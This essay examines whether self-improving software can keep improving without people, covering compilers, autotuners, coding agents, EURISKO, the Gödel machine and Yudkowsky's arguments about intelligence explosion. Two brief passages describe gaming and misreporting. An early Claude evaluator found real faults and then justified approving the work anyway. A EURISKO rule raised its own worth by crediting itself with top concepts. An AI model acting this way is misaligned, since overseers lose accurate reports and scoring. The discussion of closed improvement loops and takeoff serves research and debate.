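# Can Code Keep Improving Itself Without People? Human Design, Autonomous Software and the Evidence from Program Optimisation

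## What self-improving code is, and what counts as sustaining it

Self-improving code is software that helps improve software, including its own source code. Programmers have used such software for decades, mostly without calling it that. Commenters on Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) disagreed about what those decades show. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, expected an AI to improve itself very quickly past a certain point. Tim Tyler, a programmer who had worked on refactoring tools (which rearrange code without changing what it does), objected that machines had long been improving code, sometimes their own, in "thousands, or even millions of tiny steps". Another reader replied that the machines were not writing the code for any of those steps. Yudkowsky thought that a compiler applied to its own code would speed up once and then stop improving.

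Both sides were referring to the same tools, so much of their disagreement was about terminology. People now use the same terms for AI agents that edit their own source code.

### Compilers, tuners and agents

An optimising compiler translates a programmer's source code into the machine code that a processor runs, and makes the result faster or smaller without changing what it computes. If a loop multiplies the same two numbers on each of a million passes, the compiler moves the multiplication out of the loop so that the program does it only once. The compiler follows rules that its developers wrote in advance, and it usually does not run the program to check whether a rule helped.

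An autotuner runs the program it is improving, as it automatically searches over settings or variants of that program. *Record-Remix-Replay* (Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the tuner generates a configuration, executes the program with it, measures the time or energy used, and uses the result to choose the next configuration. A tuner for a graphics chip might try different numbers of threads and different tile sizes (how large a block of data the program handles at once) and keep the fastest combination. The set of variants that a search can produce is its search space. In autotuning, according to *Tuning the Tuner* (2025), that space holds only "functionally-equivalent" versions of the code, meaning versions that do the same job.

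A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and code how to write and edit programs. Given a slow sorting routine and a request to speed it up, it returns a new routine that may not be faster, and the model cannot time it on its own. A coding agent is a language model together with a harness, the ordinary code that holds the model's prompts, tools, memory and control flow and lets it read files, run programs and try again over many steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguish an agent, which runs a model in a loop with tools and memory, from a model that someone calls once.

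In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a typical harness that runs three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and reports bugs. A harness consists of text and code files, so an agent with access to those files can rewrite it. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

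### Four steps, and who takes them

All of these tools fit into one cycle, the improvement loop. Someone or something chooses a goal, proposes a change, evaluates it, and accepts or rejects it. The evaluator can be a test, a timer, a benchmark, a proof checker, or a person reading the code.

| Case | Chooses the goal | Proposes the change | Evaluates it | Accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer with a compiler | Person | Person rewrites the source; compiler transforms it by fixed rules | Person, with tests and a timer | Person |
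| Autotuner | Person, once | Program, inside a search space that a person laid out | Program runs and times each candidate | Program keeps the best |
| Coding agent with human review | Person, for each task | Language model | Automatic tests, then a person | Person |
| Agent that edits itself | Person, once, by picking a benchmark | Agent, on its own code | Automatic run of the benchmark | Fixed rule in the surrounding program |

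The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems Chen and colleagues survey, is an example of the last row because it keeps an archive of changes to its own code and tests each one on coding benchmarks.

A loop has a human in it when a person performs or approves at least one of the four steps in every cycle. It is autonomous when it runs many cycles with no person acting in it, even if people built it and set its goal. By that definition the autotuner, an old and fairly simple technology, is just as autonomous as the agent that edits itself. Autonomy is easy to achieve when results can be judged by measuring running time. Unlike the agent, the autotuner does not change from one cycle to the next; it improves only the program it is tuning.

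### Changing, getting better, and getting better at getting better

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels of self-improving software that people often confuse.

Code can change itself without improving. Some computer viruses rewrite their own instructions to evade detection software, but their underlying algorithm stays the same. Code can also get better, as when a genetic algorithm breeds and selects program settings against a fixed measure of fitness. Yampolskiy expects diminishing returns to set in quickly at this level, once the search has found the easy gains. His top level, recursive self-improvement, requires a system that "gets better at getting better", so each new version must be better than the original at producing the next one. In 2015 he knew of no working software that did this. He also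 excluded gains from buying more of the same hardware. More memory or a faster processor makes almost any program run better, but it does not make a system better at improving itself.

The autotuner is at the middle level. *Tuning the Tuner* goes a little further. It adds a second tuner that searches for better settings for the first tuner's search algorithm, so that later searches go better, but nothing improves the second tuner.

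Self-improving code forms a loop when the output of one round does the work of the next. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) uses a strict version of this idea to decide which systems belong in a census of self-improving agents. The system must read evidence from its own runs and modify its own data, harness or weights (the numbers inside a trained model). The modified system must then carry out the next round, and there must be a measured result on a named benchmark. Meeting these conditions shows that a system completed the loop, but not that the second round went any better than the first.

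The boundary of the "self" is also unclear. Yampolskiy allows for an indirect kind of recursive improvement, in which human scientists and their software together build better software, but he hesitates to call it self-improvement because the scientists themselves do not change. Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, treats people and machines together as the system that improves itself.

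In the widest survey of current research, Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74 per cent of them from 2026, by what the system improves and how closed the improvement loop is. In 393 papers the system improves its behaviour while in use, which includes rewriting its harness; in 340 it trains on data or rewards that it generated; in 318 it improves the evaluator; and in 139 it does AI research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

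Nearly all the papers fall into the middle group. The closed-loop row is sparse everywhere, and its most consequential cell is for systems that rewrite their own definition of "better". Chen and colleagues point out that this picture includes work inside the leading AI companies only so far as the companies publish it. Their second axis also covers only three of the four steps. It records who validates a change against the current goal, but they state that neither axis records whether that goal is still the right one. A loop they class as "closed" may therefore still be working towards a target that a person set and has not reviewed since.

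### One bond, or reinvested coupons

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not settle how much has to happen before improvement counts as sustained. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some writers use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for fully autonomous growth.

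Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares a self-optimising compiler to a single bond bought by an imaginary friend. The friend earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it, until he buys one $10,000 bond that pays a coupon of $500 a year, which he also spends. He has used his earnings to raise his earning power and thinks he has discovered compound interest, but his income has gone from $100,000 to $100,500 and will stay there. Had he put $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the coupons, his capital would grow by 4 per cent a year, and each year's addition would be larger than the one before.

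The return coefficient, k, measures this difference as the ratio of each gain to the one before it. If k is 0.5, a first gain of 10 points brings a second of 5 and a third of 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The reinvested coupons have a k of 1.04, while the single bond has a k of zero because its income rises once and that rise produces no further gain.

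Sustained improvement means that each gain makes further gains easier, so that progress continues without a growing input from outside. A chart of past progress cannot show this by itself. Suppose the friend buys a $100 bond every year out of his salary. His income climbs by $5 each year, so the gains do not shrink and k appears to be 1, but no gain has helped to bring about the next, because his salary pays for every bond. A software tool that gets somewhat better every year because the same ten engineers keep working on it has the same growth curve.

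Yudkowsky's remedy is to give the friend an unexpected $10,000 and watch his earning power. If he still buys just one $100 bond a year, the windfall changes nothing in the long run. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, his income goes up by $250 a year, and the feedback is real. If he reinvests only a tenth of one per cent of everything, the feedback is still real, but so weak that almost any other process would outpace it. The general test is to raise the level from outside, hold everything else fixed, and see how much the rate of progress rises, if at all.

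Yudkowsky tried the test on computer chips, since chip designers use computers. He asked what would have happened if Intel's engineers had been stuck with computers from 1998, or had received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that little would change, with chips doubling in capacity every seventeen or nineteen months instead of every eighteen. A reader who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, told him he was wrong. The reader said that better chips depend on physical simulations, that simulations depend on computing power, and that the relationship was "close to linear". The reader estimated that design cycles might run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead, although much of the laboratory work on shrinking the circuits would not. Yudkowsky replied that he had not realised how heavily the engineers relied on simulation. The test was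 useful here, but answering it well required knowledge of how chips are designed.

He compared it with a deliberately unrealistic case in which the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. After six doublings in chip performance, the engineers would work 64 times as fast. An agent that edits its own code resembles this second case because the worker is also the product, but we can't infer the size of the effect from this resemblance.

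The test for such an agent would be to give an early version and a much improved one the same computing budget and the same evaluator, then measure how much further each improves. The improved version has fewer easy gains left to find, so it may progress more slowly even if it is the better programmer. The test measures only the net effect of its greater skill and the scarcer gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for what it calls self-sustaining acceleration. With outside inputs fixed, the percentage growth rate must be higher when the level is higher. Compound interest at a constant 4 per cent sustains itself but does not meet this standard, because its growth rate stays the same as the balance grows.

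### Two meanings of "without people"

"Without people" can mean that no person acts in each cycle, or that no person is ever needed. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists two related terms from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. His "maximalist" version is an AI system that can autonomously design its own successor. His "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, which may have people in every cycle. The paper also lists a finer scale from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Machines reach "adequacy" in a field when they can just barely produce its output with all the humans gone, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed it up. At adequacy, improvement could therefore continue without people but be far slower than with them.

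The answers to the two questions can easily differ. An autotuner runs unattended until it reaches the limits of the search space a person defined. The Anthropic harness wrote software for hours without intervention, but the engineer had supplied the request and written the grading criteria. The engineer had also found that Claude "out of the box" was a poor tester, which identified real faults and then justified approving the work anyway. Making the evaluator usable took several rounds of reading its logs, finding where its judgement differed from the engineer's, and rewriting its prompt. When a stronger model came out, the engineer removed parts of the harness that the model no longer needed. A count of unattended hours would miss all of this work because it happened between runs.

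## The view that people must supply each new design

The engineer's work between runs is the kind of contribution that sceptics of self-improving code have in mind. In their view, software can apply an idea tirelessly, but a person has to have the idea first. That was the point of the reply to Tim Tyler in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that "the machines themselves are not writing the code". (The reply may be later than 2008, since readers went on adding to the thread for at least four years.) Spelled out in full, the argument runs like this:

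1. Each real advance in programming tools has needed a new concept.
2. Tools apply such concepts but have not produced them.
3. So if people left, the tools would use up the concepts they already had, and progress would stop.

Compilers fit this view well. Somebody had to work out how to recognise a multiplication that can safely move out of a loop, and then write the rule for it. Running the compiler repeatedly does not produce new rules. Text editors are similar. A programmer with a good idea for a new editor can write it using a mediocre one, and a better editor would save some typing but would not supply the idea.

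On this view, progress would stop eventually, but not at once. Tyler gave an example, although he was arguing for gradual progress by people and machines together. A program that learns to remove unnecessary conditions from loops can do so throughout its own code, but it then stops improving because it has learned only that one trick. Another reader objected to the word "learns", arguing that a program that worked out the trick for itself would need a fairly general ability to learn, so it would go on to find other tricks, each of which would speed up the search for the next. The same reader allowed that later tricks might be harder to find and worth less. A program that found the first trick itself might therefore find others, but one that was given the trick by a person has no means of doing so.

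The reader who replied to Tyler conceded that self-improvement would be different from what Tyler was describing if machines wrote the code, and did so faster than people. The reply was therefore about who was doing the work at the time, not about what machines can ever do. Machines have since taken on more of that work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anyone who still holds that people must supply each new design has to base that view on who has the ideas rather than on who writes the code.

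### AM and EURISKO

The best-known early attempt to make a program supply its own concepts is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived in 1976. It was a response to the limits of his earlier program, AM, the Automated Mathematician. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. AM went from sets to numbers and from addition to multiplication. One heuristic was to explore the inverses of interesting functions, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme examples, which led it to the primes, numbers with only two divisors. After about 200 discoveries, the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent, and AM began defining concepts like numbers that are both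 odd and even. Lenat added some heuristics by hand, and the share rose slightly.

Lenat and Brown argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its existing heuristics were about sets and worked badly in number theory. The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as another field, so that the program could experiment with them as it had with numbers.

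At first this failed, and Lenat explains why in *EURISKO* (1983). AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP and made small edits to it. For example, an edit that makes multiplication use the same number for both inputs produces squaring. Such edits often turned one useful concept into another because LISP is closely related to mathematics. LISP is not closely related to rules of thumb, and when Lenat applied the same edits to good ones, the new rules were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

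His solution was a new language in which each heuristic is a record with dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and properties. One slot holds the heuristic's estimated worth, and another records its creator. A heuristic usually still makes sense after a small edit to one slot. The heuristics for editing heuristics have the same form, so they can be edited too. For example, EURISKO began with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and moved on to one to investigate cases close to the extremes.

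The new language is good evidence for the claim that advances need new concepts. The project was stuck until a person found a better way to represent heuristics, and finding it took most of the conceptual effort. Lenat says the language took shape "partly by design and partly by evolution", so the program's own runs may have contributed, but the decisive idea was his.

Lenat also stored EURISKO's main loop as editable records. The program chose a broad topic, then a task within it, then a rule to apply, and reviewed the outcome at each level. It could make small changes to this process. In one run it gave the Traveller game its own task list, separate from other games, and merged the lists again days later when it was running out of things to try. Lenat had originally wanted EURISKO to rewrite its control code in meaningful ways, but he reported that those attempts "always resulted in bugs",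 which he blamed on the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

### What EURISKO won, and who won it

EURISKO's most famous result came from Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet within a budget of a trillion credits. A fleet can have up to a hundred ships, each with some fifty design factors. Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts, from Acceleration to Meson Gun, and left the program running at night to design fleets and pit them against each other. If a weapon did badly, its recorded worth went down. The worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100, on a scale up to 1,000, because ships could cheaply carry enough armour to stop them.

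After some 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Its rivals typically had about 20 agile ships with one enormous gun each. In the first battle of the 1981 championship, EURISKO lost 50 of its 96 ships and its opponent lost 19 of 20. EURISKO's fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round while the rest of its fleet was destroyed.

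EURISKO won again in 1982, although the organisers had changed the rules and published the final version only about a week beforehand. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year a week would not have been long enough to find a winning design. The second time, the program had general heuristics from the earlier game that still applied. This is a small example of one gain making a later one easier, which sustained improvement requires. Lenat also knew more about the game by then, so the heuristics may not explain all of the time saved.

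Each morning Lenat read Eurisko's overnight results, encouraged the conjectures that looked fruitful and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40, and wrote that neither could have won alone. In his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught faulty rules. He added that those faults would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time before being corrected by Eurisko", so some of his 60 per cent was for saving time on corrections that he expected the program to make eventually. If his account is right, a person supplied the starting concepts, the language and much of the selection, but not each new design.

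Some of the pruning removed new rules that did little except trigger themselves, which put the program into an infinite loop. Another rule kept rising in worth until Lenat found that it was searching for the most highly rated concepts and entering its own name as their creator. Here Lenat was checking the program's scoring, and a program would need such checks even if it had plenty of good ideas.

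EURISKO's results elsewhere were more modest. In chip design, it found a new configuration for a memory cell, but the most efficient way to build the cell was on a Möbius strip, a one-sided band with a half twist. Given concepts about LISP, EURISKO modified parts of itself to make them more efficient. A compiler can produce similar gains, which do not make a program better at finding ideas.

### Why it ran down

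EURISKO's discoveries did not lead to a growing stream of further discoveries, and Lenat moved on. He blamed the program's lack of knowledge. According to the EURISKO article on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI, someone had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every field the program was to work in. Lenat tried to solve this with Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense concepts and facts joined to an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them.

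Lenat's theory of heuristics helps to explain this answer. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), he suggested that they are "compiled hindsight", or short summaries of what has worked before. A program entering a new field has no past results to summarise. Traveller was a favourable case because a simulator could run thousands of battles overnight. Most fields have no simulator that fast, so a program either starts with somebody else's experience or spends a long time gathering its own.

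Yudkowsky blamed EURISKO's lack of insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search space. EURISKO made its changes either by blind variation or by following simple rules, and neither method covers a huge space quickly. In effect, its return coefficient was below 1. He did not believe Cyc would solve this problem. He wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, and that recording many sentences is a poor substitute because people find it much easier to recite facts than to describe how they learn.

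If Lenat was right, researchers should give EURISKO a great deal of knowledge and run it again. Yudkowsky's explanation implies that the extra knowledge would help only until the program had exhausted it, and that researchers should look for a better learning method instead. Both men treated what EURISKO lacked as something people might supply once, however large the job, so neither explanation implies that people must keep supplying designs in every cycle. EURISKO's failure is therefore weaker support for the sceptics' conclusion than it first appears.

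### Doubts about the evidence

It is also uncertain how much of this EURISKO did itself. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) criticised Lenat for never releasing the source code despite requests, and said that, as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed the results. It raised the possibility that EURISKO was a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people watching. The comparison fits because Lenat sorted the program's output every morning.

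In at least one serious attempt to rebuild AM, Ken Haase at MIT wrote Cyrano in the 1980s, which went from set operations to the concept of number, much as AM had. This makes AM's early progress more believable, but it is not evidence of who designed the Traveller fleets. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM's promise "was not borne out", as no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure for the field, because researchers had not run the follow-up studies that would explain why it worked and why it stopped.

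One contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a 2013 forum discussion, thought that Lenat himself probably won the tournament, using EURISKO as a tool for simulations too tedious to do by hand. But Lenat was a newcomer who beat dedicated players two years running, which suggests that the program contributed something important. Still, a clever person reading the output of a good simulator might have done as well. Rerunning EURISKO without the morning pruning, and scoring the results against the same opponents, would have largely settled the question.

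These doubts both support and weaken the sceptics' case. If Lenat had most of the ideas, EURISKO was one more tool that applied a person's concepts. But it was then mostly a simulator, and its failure to keep improving itself is weak evidence about programs that can invent.

### The bootstrap fallacy

J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) reports that a fairly strong following in AI and cognitive science generalised from such failures and regarded the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Self-improvement had been one of the seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI research its name, but after half a century attempts to achieve it had stalled. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Genetic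 programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, reached the same limit as AM and EURISKO.

Hall also gives a reason why automatic programming, the attempt to have software write software from a description, had stalled. The computer scientist Lou Steinberg told him that a description much simpler than the program makes sense only to a reader who knows a lot about the world. For example, a request for "a booking system for a dentist" leaves out that patients cancel appointments and dentists take lunch breaks. This agrees with Lenat's diagnosis and explains why people kept doing so much of the design work.

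A more theoretical argument for the fallacy concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others. Every learner needs one, because any set of observations fits infinitely many explanations. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrows what the system can learn, and makes it more likely to settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Weakening the bias keeps the system general but makes it too slow for sizeable problems. On this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited, and somebody outside it has to change the bias when it gets stuck.

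Hall accepted that particular machines had failed in this way but did not accept that all possible machines must. One of his counterexamples is evolution, which also searches, builds a structure and then faces a larger space. By the logic applied to AM, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. His preferred counterexample is the scientific community. A single scientist may keep the wrong bias for life, but a community contains many biases, and eventually somebody has one that fits. Hall saw no upper bound on what science can learn, so he concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, and that people who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of them.

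This is better evidence that self-improvement is possible than that it can be sustained. The number of scientists and their funding grew enormously over the centuries in which science sped up, so its record does not show that progress can continue without growing input. Hall expected unlimited feedback only after AI systems had reached the level of research scientists and formed a community, and he thought any take-off would be slower than many writers imagined. He also warned that a machine able to build its equal might be unable to build anything better.

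Current arguments again raise the need for variety. Salvaggio compares a closed improvement loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. AI agents that work together are usually copies of one trained model, so a thousand of them may add little variety. He accepts that models have become much better at coding and mathematics, but he attributes this to training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and he doubts that the improvement carries over to choosing hypotheses or abandoning a failed approach. He argues that something has to produce the signal that guides improvement, and something has to change that signal when it is no longer the right one. His claim is milder than the old one, because he calls the problem of variety difficult but "not an impossible task" and says only that models cannot generate good signals "right now".

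### How much past failure proves

The weakest part of the three-step argument is the move from "tools have not produced new concepts" to "tools will not". The premise also needs qualifying because, if Lenat's account is accurate, EURISKO produced a fleet design and design rules that experienced players had missed. The record better supports the narrower claim that no program of that period produced concepts that made it much better at producing further concepts. The most direct test was EURISKO's attempts to improve its own control code, which failed.

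A failure is strong evidence of impossibility only if the attempt would probably have succeeded had success been possible. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether machines can ever invent concepts of this kind, and thinks that, if they can, EURISKO had a 5 per cent chance of showing it. EURISKO's failure should then raise their probability of impossibility from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. If they had put its chance of success at 90 per cent, the same failure would raise it to about 91 per cent. The 5 per cent figure seems much closer to the truth, because EURISKO ran on one office computer in the early 1980s, with little computing power and knowledge. Language models trained on vast amounts of code and text therefore provide a far more informative test.

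Hall's own forecast shows how badly a record of failure can mislead. Automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI in 2007, so he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Less than twenty years later, programming was one of the things AI did best.

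## The view that software can be built to improve itself

People use programming to build AI, so a machine that programs well could work on its own successor. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would need to invent only the first machine.

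Good (1962) had described how self-improvement might start in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a human baby. He thought a little more money would bring it to the level of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

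Good admitted that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, but he thought this unlikely. In a note, he considered whether brains above a certain size become impossible to organise, which would explain why people are not cleverer. He preferred other explanations, such as that a bigger head would make a person top-heavy.

The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but leaves out how much better. If the return coefficient, k, is well below 1, every machine is better than the one before, but the total improvement levels off.

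In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identifies the missing premise with what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky also describes how this premise could fail. If most search problems need exponentially more work for each further gain, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only the logarithm of w. With 1,000 units of work, its first gain is about 6.908. Adding that to its working capacity raises the next gain only to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.

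### The Gödel machine

Good did not explain how a machine would determine that a new design was better. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that the machine should prove that the new design was better. The Gödel machine is an abstract design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that controls rewrites. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

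The machine starts with an ordinary program for doing its job, such as controlling a robot, and this program need not be very good. It also has a list of axioms, or statements that it takes as true. They describe what each hardware instruction does and costs, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's entire starting code. They also define its utility function, a numerical measure of success. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect between now and the end of its life. The machine then works as follows:

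1. The ordinary program carries on with its job while a proof searcher uses part of the computer's time.
2. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. Each line of a proof is an axiom, a recorded observation, or a consequence of earlier lines. These programs can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's code.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof states that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
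4. If it does, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher itself. Otherwise the search continues.

For example, the searcher might find a way to make one of its own subroutines run twice as fast. A short proof that the change would save more time over the machine's life than the rewrite takes could be enough, so the searcher would not have to calculate the change's exact utility. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one.

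Schmidhuber's optimality theorem guarantees that any rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. Before changing its code, the machine must prove that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone, which includes continuing the search and using whatever turns up later. The machine therefore cannot get stuck on a mediocre design in the way an ordinary search can when it accepts every small gain.

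The guarantee depends on the machine's axioms, which must be consistent, and on its utility function and initial proof searcher. It does not ensure that the machine will ever find a rewrite. A rewrite that raises utility also need not make the machine better at improving itself. Schmidhuber mentions environments where repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward. There the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time, an optimal rewrite that would leave it unable to rewrite itself again.

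The Gödel machine has remained theoretical, partly because some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot adopt a rewrite if the claim that it is useful is one of those statements. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, because he thought that "humans cannot do much either" without a proof. But programmers often keep a new version without proof, after running it on some examples and seeing that it is faster. An autotuner also needs only a faster measured time to accept a change. The Gödel machine can run code too and record the result as a theorem, but it must then prove that the rewrite will be beneficial over the rest of its lifetime.

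The time needed to find proofs is probably the bigger obstacle. Trying every proof in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length. Schmidhuber's searcher does better by giving each proof-writing program a share of the time that depends on its probability, with shorter programs getting more. This is the best possible method up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If there are 16 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of one in 16^20, so finding it takes roughly 10^24 times as long as running it. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about two weeks for each step of that program. The machine could in principle find a proof that justifies switching to a faster searcher, but it would have to find that first proof with the slow one. The coding agents that take their name from the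 Gödel machine use benchmark tests instead of proofs.

### Why no compiler is perfect

A related result in logic limits what compilers can do. Suppose a perfect optimising compiler could turn any program into the shortest program with the same behaviour. It would reduce every program that runs forever without producing output to a single instruction that jumps back to itself, because that is the shortest program that behaves this way. A programmer could then find out whether any program ever stops by removing its output instructions, making it print one word on finishing, and checking whether the compiler reduced it to that single instruction. But Turing proved that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program, so the perfect compiler cannot exist.

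Any optimising compiler can be improved, a result that compiler writers jokingly call their "full employment theorem". Ward (2001) gives a short version of the argument in *Re: Stack based-Register Based*, a message to a newsgroup about compilers. For any optimising compiler, some program runs forever without the compiler detecting it. Somebody can add a line to the compiler that recognises that program and gives the right answer. The new compiler is better on that program and just as good on all others, but it must also miss some program that runs forever, so the process never ends.

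There is therefore always room for a better compiler, and a program can find the missed cases as well as a person can. For any correct compiler, it is possible to write a program that compiles its own source code with that compiler and inspects the result. If the result is the one-instruction loop, the program stops; otherwise it runs forever. A correct compiler cannot return the loop, because the program would then stop. It must return something else, so the program runs forever and the compiler has missed this case. A short script could build such a program for each compiler in turn, add the special case, and keep producing better compilers indefinitely without people.

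These compilers would be useless in practice, because they improve only on programs that nobody needs to compile. The theorem guarantees an endless supply of improvements but no minimum size for them, so the return coefficient could still be far below 1.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky's claim that a compiler applied to itself would get faster only once was part of a larger argument he made in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted that software that improves itself would either "flatline" or "FOOM", his word for surging far past human ability within weeks or hours. He thought steady progress at a pace people could follow was very unlikely.

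Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI asked to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but the AI can use the solution to improve its own memory. It then tackles the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky thought this had no precedent in human history. Farming and science helped people gather knowledge faster, but each generation still had roughly the same brains.

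A compiler gains little from repeatedly improving itself. It might become 50 per cent faster, but then its rules can find nothing more to improve. EURISKO managed a few more rounds before it stopped making progress. In both cases, the software was far less able to make improvements than the people who had created it.

Yudkowsky expected the change to come when an AI could do AI theory as researchers do. In *Hard Takeoff*, his next post in the debate, he wrote that the AI would have to be able to rewrite the standard AI textbook, not just edit its own source code. Such an AI would have the insight into its own design that he thought EURISKO lacked.

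Yudkowsky took k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. If k is 0.9994, one neutron leads to about 1,700 in total before the chain dies out. If k is 1.0006, the number keeps growing. He described how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago crossed the threshold of k = 1 in 1942 by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off, until one more pull of twelve inches set it doubling every two minutes. Fermi had calculated beforehand roughly where the threshold lay. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood intelligence well enough to make the same calculation for an AI.

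Resources also affect whether the threshold is crossed. More uranium raises k because each neutron has more atoms to hit. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought an AI that was improving itself slowly might cross the threshold by getting much more computing power. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster at finding improvements, each improvement would apply to all the extra hardware.

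Yudkowsky's main evidence against sharply diminishing returns was human evolution. Natural selection is a slow, blind search, and he treated its strength as roughly constant, yet each further step towards the human brain did not take ten times as long as the last. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. Hanson replied that the modest difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to show that returns did not diminish. Even if Yudkowsky was right about evolution, the same may not hold for engineers, who can pick the easiest gains first.

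### What feedback does to a growth curve

Yudkowsky uses a substitution to show how feedback changes growth. Without feedback, the level reached, y, depends only on how long an outside force has been at work, so y = F(t). With feedback, the same function gives the speed of progress at each level, so dy/dt = F(y). This turns steady growth, y = t, into dy/dt = y, the equation for compound interest.

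In the more dramatic case, y = e^t becomes dy/dt = e^y. *Sustained Strong Recursion* derives this from the imaginary chip engineers who are software running on their own chips. Let y be the research time they have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with research, it equals e^y. Chip speed also determines how fast the engineers experience time, so dy/dt = e^y.

Rewriting the equation as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrating both sides from y = 0 and t = 0 gives 1 − e^(−y) = t, or y = −ln(1 − t). The value of y is about 2.3 at t = 0.9 and about 4.6 at t = 0.99, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1.

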